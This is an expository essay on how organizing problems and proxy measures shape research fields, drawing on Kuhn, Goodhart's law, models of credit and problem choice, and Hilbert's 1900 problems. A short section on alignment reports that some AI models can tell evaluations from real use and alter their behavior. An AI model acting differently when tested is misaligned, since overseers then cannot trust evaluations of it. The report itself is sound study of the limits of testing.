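# How organizing problems steer research fields toward hard goals or easy substitutes

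## What an organizing problem does for a field

An organizing problem is a stated question, challenge or test that many researchers treat as a shared aim and use to judge each other's progress. Examples include David Hilbert's 1900 list of open questions in mathematics, the robot-car races that the US defense research agency DARPA ran in the 2000s, and the scored tests on which machine-learning groups compete. Such a problem can draw people into work on a hard long-run goal, but it can also reward work on an easier substitute.

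The problem of deriving the Moon's observed motion from Newton's laws of motion and gravitation led eighteenth-century mathematicians to deep work. They failed for decades, and the historian of science Thomas Kuhn recounts in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that some of them suggested altering the law of gravity so that it departed from the inverse square at small distances. Kuhn comments that this would have defined a new puzzle and left the old one unsolved. Mathematicians kept the law, and in 1750 one of them found out how to apply it successfully. Euler, Lagrange, Laplace and Gauss did some of their best work on related problems, such as the motion of three or more bodies that all attract each other. By contrast, entrants in the Loebner Prize, a contest for programs that hold typed conversations, found that their programs could fool judges with evasions and faked typing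 errors, without any understanding of language.

The *target* of an organizing problem is the long-run goal behind it. For the Moon, the target was a theory that accounts for motion in the heavens, and for the conversation contest it was a machine that thinks. A *proxy* is something easier to measure or achieve that people use in place of the target. The contest used judges' impressions as its proxy. The *framing* is how someone states the problem, and it determines what counts as an answer and which approaches look relevant. For example, mathematicians who held Newton's law fixed could not accept an altered law as a solution, and contest organizers who scored impressions had to accept tricks as answers. *By-products* are the methods, concepts, tools and trained people that come out of work on a problem, apart from the answer. A *foothold* is a part of the problem where a newcomer can start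 and tell whether they are making progress. Anyone who could do the mathematics could compute a position for the Moon and compare it with the sky.

Researchers can't work directly on a distant goal like "understand the heavens", so they need a more immediate problem as a proxy. The proxy is useful as long as progress on it still brings them closer to the goal.

### What researchers get from a shared problem

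An organizing problem's most basic contribution is a definition of success. A problem is well defined if anyone who understands the statement can recognize a solution. A rough test is to show a proposed answer to fifty people in the field and ask whether it settles the question. Number theorists would mostly agree. People in a young field would split, which means they have not yet settled on a common problem, even though they work on the same topic.

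They also get context, an account of why an answer would be valuable, why it is hard to find and where existing methods fall short. A specialist may need only a few paragraphs of it, while an outsider may need months of reading before the question looks interesting. The same account provides footholds, since the point where known techniques stop working is a natural place for a newcomer to begin.

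Solving an organizing problem also earns a researcher immediate standing, because the whole field already knows that the problem is important and difficult. Someone who solves an equally hard problem that nobody has heard of must first persuade colleagues that it was worth solving.

Credit of this kind favors problems that are easy to explain, whatever their value, because they reach more people. A valuable problem that takes a year to understand earns little credit. Researchers without a reputation can also hardly get a new problem read, let alone adopted. This argument rests on the experience of people in one small field, who offer no measurements. If it is right, a field can drift toward easier questions without anyone cheating or lowering a standard.

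### Solvable problems and important ones

Kuhn called the shared assumptions, methods and model solutions that guide a field a *paradigm*. Before a field has one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, rival schools put much of their energy into arguing over fundamentals. Then one school solves some of the shared problems so impressively that people leave the other schools to join it. Its solution becomes a model that researchers use to find new puzzles, solve them and judge later solutions.

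In Kuhn's account, an achievement creates the paradigm, so even a well-written list of open questions cannot create one alone. But a good list can prepare a field for such an achievement. If researchers already agree on which unsolved problems matter and can check proposed answers, they adopt the concepts and methods behind the first real solution.

Kuhn describes most research under a paradigm as puzzle-solving, and he uses jigsaws to explain what counts as a puzzle. A puzzle must have an assured solution. Pieces mixed from two different boxes are very hard to assemble, but they do not test skill, because there may be no picture to find. A puzzle must also have rules. A child could arrange the pieces into a prettier picture than the one on the box without solving the jigsaw, which requires using every piece, plain side down, with no gaps. A puzzle need not be important, and Kuhn notes that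 pressing problems, such as finding a cure for cancer or a lasting peace, are often not puzzles.

Researchers choose their problems partly because they expect to be able to solve them. Kuhn thinks this helps explain why science seems to advance so fast, since people concentrate on questions that only their own lack of ingenuity should keep them from answering. He also acknowledges that a paradigm can cut a community off from socially important problems that nobody can state in its terms, and that it can lead people to ignore data. For example, some eighteenth-century experimenters measured electrical attraction with a pan balance, but their colleagues paid little attention because the results were neither consistent nor simple and no one could use them to develop the existing theory.

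A solvable problem can still be hard. The Moon's motion was a puzzle in Kuhn's full sense, because everyone who trusted Newton could assume it had a solution, yet it defeated very good mathematicians for decades. The trouble comes when a target such as peace or a cure for cancer has no assured solution, and researchers work instead on a smaller problem that does. The smaller problem may be a real part of the target or may only resemble one, but solving it is equally satisfying in both cases.

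Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, used to press his colleagues about their choice of problems. Wentworth's *Research Hamming Questions* recounts that he first asked people what the important problems in their field were, and a week or so later asked which important problems they were working on. Eventually he asked why they were at Bell Labs if their work was unimportant and unlikely to lead to anything important. Hamming's view is closer to Kuhn's than these questions suggest, because he called a problem important only if there was also a reasonable attack, some plausible way to begin. Both men would leave a cure for cancer alone until someone had found such a way. But Kuhn describes how research communities choose problems, while Hamming wanted each researcher to ask whether their own choices were likely to lead to anything important.

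Wentworth turns Hamming's question into a set of prompts for a whole field. What would the field have achieved if it were perfect? Where does the lack of a measurement hold it back? Where are people struggling because they have put the problem in the wrong language? Another prompt is to look for places where a field pursues things that appear to address the main problem but will not help with it. This prompt is named after pica, a condition in which someone short of iron craves ice, which contains none.

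Hamming's test is hard to apply in a field without a paradigm, where nobody can say yet what a reasonable attack would be. A reply in the comments on Wentworth's essay suggests picking a problem that would be easy if one really understood the subject, and then trying to solve it. The problem is a deliberate proxy, chosen for what people learn while working on it. It stays useful only as long as they remember why they picked it, because someone can solve it with a trick and learn nothing.

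### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement of how proxies fail came from central banking. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to steer the money supply, which was more manageable, as a step toward that goal. Each bank picked the measure of money that had until then kept the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The economist Charles Goodhart, in *Goodhart's law* (2018), grants that the oil shock and the upheavals of 1973–74 could explain some of this, but he was struck that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen.

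Goodhart said at a conference in Sydney in July 1975 that a steady statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when someone uses it to control something. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, lists his paper on British monetary management as the first to refer to Goodhart's law. He later wrote that he had meant the line as a joke and had based it on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

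The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, an essay on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her "target" is whatever people aim at, which is the proxy in the vocabulary above, not the long-run goal. Her version is also more absolute than Goodhart's, which claimed only a tendency. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* explains that once academics know their livelihood depends on counts of publications and citations, they change both their behavior and their idea of quality. Managers change too, replacing informed judgment with numbers.

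Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, give a more exact definition. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimization destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy that someone uses for it. They separate four ways in which this happens:

- Regressional: anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors, so the top scorer is usually partly lucky.
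- Extremal: people push the measure to values at which nobody had ever observed its link to the goal, and the link does not hold there.
- Causal: someone acts on the measure in a way that bypasses the goal, like a teacher who raises marks by altering them.
- Adversarial: other people with aims of their own exploit the measure, as in the (possibly legendary) tale of colonial subjects who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

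Some of these should worry a field much more than others. The regressional effect is unavoidable but often mild, because in the simplest case high scorers are still better on average than everyone else, just by less than their scores suggest. In the other cases, further effort can be wasted or do harm. Manheim and Garrabrant also stress that the damage depends on how hard people optimize for the proxy. A test may stay useful for years if a few groups use it occasionally, but it may not if careers and money depend on it.

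### Alignment, a target without a direct test

Alignment research tries to make AI systems, including those more capable than people, pursue what their developers or users intend. Developers already train models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and they test the results. The harder aim is to know that a system will keep behaving as intended in situations nobody has tested, including some where people cannot judge its work.

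Nobody can yet test for that directly. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that behavioral tests record what a model does under a finite set of conditions. They can uncover particular failures and put bounds on compliance within those conditions, but they do not measure behavior outside them. A test can also change the behavior it measures. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that some models can tell an evaluation from real use and alter their behavior in response, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

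*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof by Agarwal that finite observations cannot in general certify a non-trivial alignment property over an unlimited range of inputs. The paper adds that particular restricted systems or properties may still be easy to check. The proof therefore still allows plenty of partial evidence about alignment.

For now, every alignment problem with a score attached is a proxy. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which reports on AI systems that work to reduce ten known failures in models, concedes that its own evaluations are proxies. It did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that someone still has to infer from results on proxies whether a system is aligned, and that researchers cannot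 rely on trial and error to expose a mistaken inference. In the Moon problem, by contrast, astronomers could expose a bad lunar theory by comparing its predictions with the Moon's observed position.

### What the evidence can show

Each kind of evidence about organizing problems has its own limits. Formal models show what researchers would do if they responded to credit, difficulty and measurement in a stated way. They can reveal a mechanism nobody had noticed, but they cannot establish that real researchers behave like that. Case histories have the detail that models lack. A historian can follow a field month by month as it drifts from a target to a proxy or keeps to the target, and can read what the participants thought they were doing. But the historian can almost never compare the field with a version of it that lacked the organizing problem.

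Publication data cover thousands of papers and can show how common a pattern is. But they omit abandoned and unpublished work, and it is hard to tell from them whether a problem made a field productive or attracted people who were already productive. Natural experiments and trials come closest to showing cause and effect, because they compare researchers affected by a change, such as a new prize or grant, with similar researchers who were not. However, most follow modest changes over a few years, while a target can take decades to reach.

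Case histories call for extra caution because people remember famous cases for how they ended. The refusal to alter Newton's law for the Moon now looks like admirable discipline because the law turned out to be adequate. Astronomers later showed the same discipline over a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, and some spent years looking for an unseen planet that would explain it. There was no such planet, and Einstein's new theory of gravity eventually explained the discrepancy. If the Moon had also required a new theory, people would now cite the refusal to alter Newton's law as an example of a field clinging to its framing. Historians also seldom write about problems that absorbed a decade of work and led nowhere, or about shortcuts that proved good enough. A tally of celebrated triumphs and fiascos therefore can't be used to estimate the odds for a problem posed today.

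## Formal models of problem choice and measured goals

### Several tasks and one score

Economists have mostly studied proxies through employment. An employer can measure only some of a worker's several tasks, and can base pay only on those measurements. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use the example of schoolteachers. Teachers paid according to their students' test scores may work harder, but they may also neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills on the test.

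A researcher who competes on a score faces the same choice. Suppose someone has ten units of effort to divide between shortcuts and understanding. Each unit spent on shortcuts adds 1 to the score and 0.2 to the target, while each unit spent on understanding adds 0.2 to the score and 1 to the target. Anyone who wants the highest score will put all ten units into shortcuts, which gives a score of 10 but only 2 of a possible 10 on the target.

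Before people aimed for it, this score may have looked like a perfect measure of the target. Someone who splits ten units of time evenly gets 6 on both the score and the target, and someone who splits five units evenly gets 3 on both. The two numbers match until a reward changes how people split their time, as one would expect from Goodhart's law.

Improving the score a little doesn't help here. If its weight on understanding rises from 0.2 to 0.9, shortcuts still add more to the score per unit, so nobody changes anything. Once the weight passes 1, all ten units go to understanding and the target reaches 10.

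The switch is abrupt because the example assumes that the tenth unit of effort is as productive as the first. Later units usually produce less, since the easy tricks run out. If results instead grow with the square root of effort, doubling a result takes four times the work. The researcher then gets the highest score by dividing effort in proportion to the squares of the weights, because at that point the last bit of effort on each activity adds equally to the score. The table shows the effort that goes into understanding and the target's result as a share of the best achievable.

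| Score's weight on understanding | Constant returns: effort on understanding | Constant returns: share of best result | Diminishing returns: effort on understanding | Diminishing returns: share of best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 20% | 0.4 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 20% | 2 | 61% |
| 1 | any split | 20–100% | 5 | 83% |
| 2 | 10 | 100% | 8 | 96% |

When shortcuts have diminishing returns, even a bad score leaves some room for understanding, and every improvement to the score helps. So it matters a great deal whether a field's shortcuts run out quickly or keep working.

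Holmstrom and Milgrom also ask whether an employer should reward the measured task at all. They assume that people enjoy work up to a point, and that up to that point they will divide their time as the employer asks. In their example, a homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not how carefully it is done. If a careless job is worthless, the best contract pays a fixed wage, because any bonus for punctuality would draw all the builder's attention to punctuality. In the ten-unit example, a researcher on a secure salary might willingly put in only six units, but all six could go to understanding. The target would then get 6, three times what it got from ten units when the score was rewarded.

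That result is extreme because the two tasks compete for the same effort one for one. When they compete only partly, and the employer can measure one of them exactly, the best reward for it equals its own value minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. Suppose a unit of measured work is worth 1 and a unit of unmeasured work 2. If each measured unit displaces 0.3 of an unmeasured one, the reward should be 0.4. If it displaces 0.6, the reward should be −0.2, and the employer should discourage the measured task even though it is useful. If working on the measured task instead makes the unmeasured one easier, the reward should be higher than the measured task's own value. Much of the argument over whether a particular score is good for a field is about which of these cases applies.

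Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest avoiding the conflict by putting the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the rest in another. A field could let some groups compete on a score while paying others a salary to study why the winning methods work. This does not help when one person has to do both kinds of work at once.

### Spreading people across problems

A field also has to divide its members among problems and approaches. The philosopher Philip Kitcher modeled in 1990 how researchers choose between rival theories. Michael Strevens argued in 2003 that the priority rule, which gives credit only to whoever produces a result first, can divide researchers efficiently.

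Suppose ten researchers want to solve the same problem. One approach has a 60% chance of working and another has a 30% chance, however many people try them. If everyone picks the likelier approach, the field has a 60% chance of success. If at least one person tries the other, the chance rises to 72%. Now suppose the researchers want only credit, and that if both approaches work, each is equally likely to finish first. When all ten use the likelier approach, each has a 6% chance of getting the credit, while the first to switch has a 21% chance. Others follow until seven people are on the likelier approach and three on the other. One person on the second approach would have been enough, so the result isn't perfect, but researchers who want only credit have covered both approaches without a planner.

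The example assumes that everyone agrees who came first, but much of the original evidence that scientists care about priority came from long and bitter disputes over that question.

Kleinberg and Oren (2011), in *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit*, argue that sharing credit equally does not always distribute researchers well across projects. In their model, researchers choose among projects that differ in importance and difficulty, and those who succeed at the same project split the credit equally. Suppose two researchers can choose an easy project worth 10, which is certain to succeed, or a hard one worth 20 with a one-in-five chance of success. If both choose the easy project, each gets 5. Working alone on the hard one brings 4 on average, so both choose the easy project and the field gets 10. If one researcher worked on each project, the field would get 14 on average.

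Two kinds of unfairness would fix this. The field could exaggerate the hard project's importance by giving it 30 units of credit. It would then be worth 6 on average to someone working alone, and one of the two researchers would switch. Or the field could give most of the shared credit to the more famous researcher, a pattern the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect. If the less famous one gets only 2 of the 10 units, that researcher would do better to choose the hard project. Kleinberg and Oren prove in general that both kinds of distortion can lead researchers who care only about credit to the best division of labor. They also show that under equal sharing, the best possible total for *n* researchers is at most 2 − 1/*n* times what they achieve by pursuing their own credit.

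A field may therefore have good reason to exaggerate the importance of a hard problem, but only up to a point. In the example, any credit between 25 and about 55 for the hard project produces the right split. Above that range, both researchers choose the hard project, and the field gets 7.2 on average, less than it would get without any exaggeration.

*Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) points out that Kleinberg and Oren's model does not include time, and that credit cannot produce the best division in every case. It models a race to solve one famous problem, in which each entrant pays a fixed startup cost and gives up other work until someone wins. In one example, three linguists with abilities of 10, 5 and 4 consider deciphering newly discovered symbols for a prize worth 20. The two strongest enter. The third stays out because the chance of winning is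 too small to justify the cost, although a third entrant would cut the expected wait by about a fifth. A prize above 24 would bring all three in. Whether that is desirable depends on how much the field gains from a quicker answer and what the third linguist would otherwise be doing.

They then let people publish partial results. If people are free to leave, this can make the answer take longer, because some who would have stayed for a complete solution instead collect credit for the easy stages and drop out. It would speed things up if everybody had to take part. A first step that earns its own credit therefore brings newcomers in, but with the risk that they stop before the hard part.

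Races can also favor quick projects over valuable ones, a problem that Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus studied in a 2017 model of the direction of innovation. Suppose a quick result is worth 10 in credit and a rival will have it within a month, while a slower result is worth 8 and nobody else will find it for ten years. A researcher who seeks credit and could win either race chooses the quick one. The field gets that result a month sooner but may wait ten years for the other. This happens because credit for priority rewards the whole discovery, however soon someone else would have made it.

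### When a distant question pays

Carnehl and Schneider (2025), in *A Quest for Knowledge*, ask how far from existing knowledge people should work. They place all questions along a line, so that neighboring questions have similar answers. The answers follow a Brownian path, the jagged curve of a continuous random walk. If people know only one answer, the variance of their best guess about another question equals the distance *d* between the two questions. For a question between two known answers a distance *X* apart, they can use both, so the variance peaks at only *X*/4, midway between them. Society acts on a guess if its variance is below some tolerance *q*, and otherwise leaves things as they are.

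A discovery is therefore valuable partly for what it reveals about nearby questions. The further a step goes beyond the frontier, the wider the gap it creates and the less accurately people can guess the answers to questions inside it. The average variance inside a gap of length *d* is *d*/6, so for gaps up to 4*q* the value of the step is *d* − *d*²/(6*q*). The value peaks at *d* = 3*q*, where it equals 1.5*q*.

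Researchers also have to search for the answer, which is harder where the variance is larger, and they may fail. So they stop somewhere between 2*q* and 3*q*, short of the best distance. Carnehl and Schneider show that each later researcher faces the same choice and does the same. The answers end up too close together, and nobody goes back to work on the questions between them.

Now suppose someone answers a question 6*q* away. The immediate value is only about 1.15*q*, because the middle of the new gap is too uncertain to act on. But the next researcher can then do better by answering the question halfway across the gap than by taking another step outward. That question has a variance of 1.5*q*, less than that of any outward step they would take, so the search is easier. Its answer also adds about 1.85*q*, more than any outward step could. The researcher therefore puts in more effort, is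 more likely to succeed, and leaves two gaps of the ideal length.

This argument depends on research being costly. If research were free, researchers would take steps of exactly 3*q*. Two such steps would produce the same knowledge as the leap and its follow-up, without the poor first period. Gans (2026), in *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge*, shows this with a two-period version of the model, in which a planner with costless research never leaps ahead to fill the gap later. But if research is very expensive, the next researcher will probably fail and the gap will stay open.

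In an earlier version of their paper, Carnehl and Schneider calculate when the leap is worthwhile. If society values each period at 90% of the one before, a leap of 6*q* beats a step of 3*q* for cost parameters between about 0.01 and 2.13. With a cost parameter of 1, the leap is better only if society values the next period at more than about 60% of the present one. The best leap is then between 5*q* and 6*q*. With a cost parameter one-tenth as large, the best leap is between 8*q* and 9*q*, and two successors are needed to fill the gap. A discovery beyond some distance is too disconnected to help later researchers, and Carnehl and Schneider call such leaps "marsshots".

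A field that already has wide gaps gains less from another leap. If an earlier leap left a gap that nobody has managed to fill, and chances to steer research are rare, it is better to finish that project first, at least if whoever steers the research is patient and researchers usually succeed.

Grants make research cheaper, but in the model even someone who can search for free chooses a distance of 3*q*. Carnehl and Schneider conclude that a funder has to promise a reward for success to get people to go farther, which is an argument for prizes for distant results. Citations could also serve as a reward, but Gans finds that giving much credit for shared contributions leads to too much gap-filling.

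In this model, a distant question is useless until someone answers it, because failed attempts leave no record. Real organizing problems can produce by-products for decades before anyone solves them, so the model undercounts their benefits. It also understates the risk, because in its main result a planner can make the first discovery happen without using any resources. A real field that aims at a distant question may fail to answer it.

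### How fast communication can end a search too soon

The philosopher Kevin Zollman argued in 2010 that communities benefit from *transient diversity*, a period in which members pursue different approaches before they agree on one. For example, if the better of two treatments does badly in its first trial through bad luck, and doctors all hear the news at once, they may all drop it. Then nobody collects the results that would correct the mistake. If the news spreads slowly, some doctors keep using the treatment long enough for its advantage to show.

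Simulations that model research as a search over a landscape support the same conclusion. Each simulated researcher has an approach made up of, say, 20 yes-or-no choices about tools, beliefs and methods. The value of each choice depends on several of the others. A researcher who improves an approach one choice at a time can therefore get stuck with one that no single change improves, even though a very different approach would be much better. David Lazer and Allan Friedman found in 2007 that when simulated researchers frequently copy their most successful neighbors, the community does better at first but worse in the long run.

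O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization*, add an AI adviser to this kind of simulation. They ran each setting 1,000 times with 100 simulated researchers. One version of the adviser recommends that researchers copy four of their choices from a top performer. Communities that used it as a guide to the literature improved quickly but became alike and settled on an inferior approach. A personalized version tries every combination of those four choices with the user's own approach and recommends the best. When researchers rarely consulted this version, their communities did better than communities without it.

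Heavy use removed that advantage. Communities also settled too early when everyone often consulted the personalized adviser, and did better when only half the members had access. In one setup, where asking for advice took the place of experimenting, heavy users did worse than a community with no AI. Late in a run the advice rarely improved anything, but asking still used up the turn. But frequent use of the personalized adviser helped on problems where each choice depended on ten others instead of five.

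A public ranking of methods probably has some of the same effect as fast copying, because it shows everyone the current best approach and rewards small changes to it. The simulations suggest that a field benefits from having some members who pay little attention to the ranking, even if they look unproductive for a while.

### When nobody knows what the target is worth

These models all assume that someone knows how valuable each piece of work is. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employer cannot measure care but knows what it is worth. In the landscape simulations, researchers see at once whether a change has helped. Carnehl and Schneider treat all questions as equally valuable and assume that everyone can see how far apart they are. They have in mind a single mature discipline, such as the study of protein structures, where similar sequences tend to fold into similar shapes.

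People in a young field disagree about these things, which makes the models' advice hard to follow. In Kleinberg and Oren's two-person example, the community can correct the outcome by offering 30 units of credit for the hard project, but only if it knows the project's chance of success. If the true chance is one in ten, the reward is worth 3 units on average and nobody switches to the hard project.

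The models make other false assumptions, some less serious than others. Researchers care about more than credit, which probably makes them less responsive to a bad score. They also hear about failed attempts from colleagues, so a field need not repeat a mistake forever, whereas in Carnehl and Schneider's basic model it does. More seriously, most of these models give researchers a fixed list of projects. In practice, people can restate a problem, and doing so may change which projects exist and how hard they are.

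In the ten-unit example, suppose the field can't tell whether understanding counts for 1 and shortcuts for 0.2, or the reverse, and thinks both equally likely. A score that directs all effort to one kind of work gives a target value of 10 or 2, which averages 6. An even split gives 6 in either case, and with diminishing returns it does better on average. So a field unsure of its target loses nothing on average by supporting two organizing problems that reward different kinds of work. If it later learns which kind matters, it will already have people who know how to do it.

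## Case history: Hilbert's problems and later lists in mathematics

In the models above, an unanswered question usually has no value. Mathematics has the longest record of what people gain from questions they fail to answer. Its best-known organizing problems are the 23 that David Hilbert published in 1900.

### How the list was made and received

Hilbert, a 38-year-old professor at Göttingen, had been invited to speak at the second International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris. Grattan-Guinness (2000), in *A Sideways Look at Hilbert's Twenty-three Problems of 1900*, reconstructs the preparations from letters. Hilbert asked friends about the topic in December 1899 and again in March, but he apparently didn't start writing until May or June, too late for the congress programme. By mid-July a friend was reading the printer's proofs of the full article, which very likely no referee had seen.

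Hilbert spoke on 8 August in the section on bibliography and history. For lack of time he described only ten problems and referred his listeners to the forthcoming article for the rest. The audience was probably small. Charlotte Angas Scott's *The International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris* (1900) reports that about 1,000 mathematicians had said they would come to the congress and hardly more than 250 did. Section meetings drew about 90 people on average. Scott called the discussion after Hilbert's talk "rather desultory". Someone claimed that a German writer had already done more on one of the problems than Hilbert acknowledged, and the Italian logician Giuseppe Peano objected that his compatriots had already found the axioms for arithmetic that Hilbert wanted. When Hilbert wrote to a friend about the congress two weeks later, he did not mention his lecture.

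Rowe (2018) writes in *On the Background to Hilbert's Paris Lecture "Mathematical Problems"* that what mattered came after the lecture. French and English translations of the full list appeared in 1902. Over the next decades the problems gained so much prestige that Hilbert's student Hermann Weyl spoke of an "honors class" of mathematicians who had solved one.

### What Hilbert thought made a good problem

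Hilbert (1900) began *Mathematical Problems* by saying that a good problem should be clear enough to explain to the first person one meets in the street, and hard enough to entice people but not so inaccessible that their efforts are futile. He also warned that nobody can reliably judge a problem's value in advance, because it depends on what science gains from the problem.

His main example was Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Hilbert called it very special and apparently unimportant. A natural approach is to split *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* into *n* factors, using complex numbers whose *n*th power is 1. If these factors broke down into primes in only one way, as ordinary whole numbers do, each would have to be almost an *n*th power, and a contradiction would follow.

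Some number systems of this kind lack unique factorization. For example, in the simpler system of numbers of the form *a* + *b*√−5, the number 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these factors breaks down further. In the 1840s Ernst Kummer restored uniqueness by introducing "ideal numbers", extra factors that such numbers can split into. This let him prove Fermat's claim for every prime exponent from 3 to 100 except 37, 59 and 67. Others extended the idea to all systems of algebraic numbers, and by 1900 Hilbert could place it at the center of number theory, although Fermat's claim had still not been proved in general.

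The example somewhat oversimplifies Kummer's motives. The historian Harold Edwards later argued that Kummer cared more about generalizing a law about the remainders of square numbers. If so, Fermat's problem was only part of his reason for inventing ideal numbers, though it gave him a striking place to apply them.

Hilbert's criteria resemble Kuhn's account of puzzles and Hamming's demand that a problem have a reasonable attack. Unlike Hamming, Hilbert was willing to choose a problem that looked unimportant, as long as it was clear and hard, and let its importance emerge later.

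### The second problem: is arithmetic consistent?

Hilbert had recently given geometry a new set of axioms. He could show that they are consistent if arithmetic is, because treating points as sets of numbers turns any contradiction in geometry into one in arithmetic. The consistency of arithmetic was still unproved, so he asked for a direct proof of it. He was convinced that a suitable modification of known methods would supply one.

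Hilbert did not at first say which methods the proof could use, but a proof that assumes more than arithmetic will not reassure someone who doubts arithmetic. A written proof is a finite string of symbols that follows fixed rules, so mathematicians can study proofs much as they study numbers. In the 1920s Hilbert asked mathematicians to show, by elementary reasoning about such strings, that none of them ends in 0 = 1. The work that followed became a field called proof theory.

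In 1931 Kurt Gödel took the same idea further and ended the hope behind it. Suppose 1 stands for "0" and 2 stands for "=". The formula 0 = 0 then gets the code 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factoring 90 recovers the formula. Whole proofs get codes in the same way, so the claim that a certain proof establishes a certain formula becomes a claim about numbers, which arithmetic can express. Gödel used this to construct a sentence G that is true exactly when the axioms do not prove it.

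If the axioms are consistent, they can't prove G. Gödel also showed that the axioms can prove this implication. So if they proved their own consistency, they would also prove G, which they can't do if they are consistent. No consistent system of this kind that contains basic arithmetic can therefore prove its own consistency, and the elementary reasoning Hilbert wanted seems to need nothing beyond arithmetic.

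Gerhard Gentzen proved arithmetic consistent in 1936, but he needed a form of induction that goes beyond ordinary arithmetic. Mathematicians still disagree about whether he and Gödel settled the problem, and the Simons Foundation's *Solved, Unsolved and Unsolvable* (2026) lists its status as "It's complicated".

Hilbert guessed wrong about the answer, but work on the problem still produced proof theory and Gödel's coding. The 1900 wording alone probably would not have led to either. It was loose enough that Peano, in Paris, could think his colleagues had already solved the problem. Gödel's result bears so directly on Hilbert's hope because Hilbert had spent a decade saying what kind of proof he wanted.

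### The tenth problem: an algorithm for equations

A Diophantine equation is a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients for which people want whole-number solutions. For example, *x*² + *y*² = 5 has the solution *x* = 1, *y* = 2, while *x*² + *y*² = 3 has none. Hilbert asked for a process that would determine, in a finite number of operations, whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution. Trying all combinations of whole numbers in turn will find a solution if there is one, but the search never ends if there is none.

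Mathematicians could give a positive answer without defining "process", since anyone can recognize one that works. To prove that no process exists, they first had to define the term, and MacTutor's *David Hilbert’s 23 Fundamental Problems* notes that Hilbert did not yet have today's definition. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing supplied it in 1936 while working on another of Hilbert's questions, whether a mechanical method can decide which statements follow from the rules of logic. Turing described a simple machine that can carry out any step-by-step calculation, then showed that no such machine can tell, for every program, whether the program will eventually stop.

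Computability theory therefore owes more to Hilbert's later work on logic than to the tenth problem. The tenth problem gave the theory a hard target in ordinary mathematics. Around 1950 Martin Davis conjectured that Diophantine equations can simulate any program. By 1961 Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson had proved this for equations that also allow unknowns as exponents, as in 2ˣ. They still had to express exponents through ordinary polynomials, and Robinson had shown that a single equation whose solutions grow in the right way would be enough. Yuri Matiyasevich found such an equation in 1970 using the Fibonacci numbers.

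For every program, then, there is an equation that has a solution exactly when the program stops. A process that could determine whether any given equation has a solution could also determine whether any given program stops, which Turing had shown to be impossible.

Hilbert had told mathematicians to *devise* a process, which, read literally, excluded the true answer, that none exists. But he had also said in his address that a proof of impossibility settles a problem. His precedents were squaring the circle and, from physics, perpetual motion, where asking why such machines fail had led to the law of conservation of energy. Because of this rule, mathematicians count the tenth problem as solved. Matiyasevich's theorem also yields a polynomial in 26 unknowns whose positive values are exactly the prime numbers.

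### The sixth problem: axioms for physics

Hilbert's sixth problem hardly met his own criteria for a problem. He wanted mathematicians to axiomatize the parts of physics in which mathematics is important, above all probability and mechanics. No single result could complete this task, and within thirty years relativity and quantum theory had changed the physics that the axioms were supposed to cover.

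But Hilbert's few paragraphs of explanation contained smaller tasks that someone could finish. One was to find axioms for probability, which Andrey Kolmogorov did in 1933. His axioms require that no probability is negative, that a certain event has probability 1, and that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up. Hilbert also wanted mathematicians to work out the limiting steps in a route the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann had sketched from the motion of atoms to the equations for flowing gases and liquids.

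The derivation starts with a gas of tiny hard balls that obey Newton's laws. As the number of balls grows and their size shrinks, so that each still travels about the same distance between collisions, the distribution of their positions and velocities should follow Boltzmann's equation. If collisions then become more and more frequent, the equations of fluid motion should emerge. But Boltzmann's equation assumes that balls about to collide are statistically independent, while balls that have collided before, directly or through others, are correlated. In 1975 Oscar Lanford derived Boltzmann's equation, but only for a fraction of the average time between collisions, which is far too short to derive the fluid equations.

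In 2025 Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma removed that limit and completed the derivation (Simons Foundation, *Hilbert's 23 Problems at ICM 2026*, 2026). They used methods from Deng and Hani's earlier solution of a similar problem about waves. The list may therefore have contributed more to the result's fame than to the decision to pursue it. Still, the list had included this workable question for 125 years, under a heading too broad ever to complete.

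### Did the list shape mathematics?

Jeremy Gray, a historian of mathematics, told the Simons Foundation that if he were Hilbert's lawyer, he would plead that the problems are "vague for a purpose". Loose wording lets later mathematicians reinterpret the problems using concepts that nobody had in 1900. For example, number theorists today mostly read the ninth problem, on a general law of reciprocity, as a question about the Langlands programme, which began in 1967.

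The sixth problem supports Gray only in part. Its broad heading allowed reinterpretation, but the specific paragraph about Boltzmann gave newcomers a place to start. The fourth problem, on geometries in which a straight line is the shortest path, inspired some work, but it is so open-ended that nobody can say whether it is solved.

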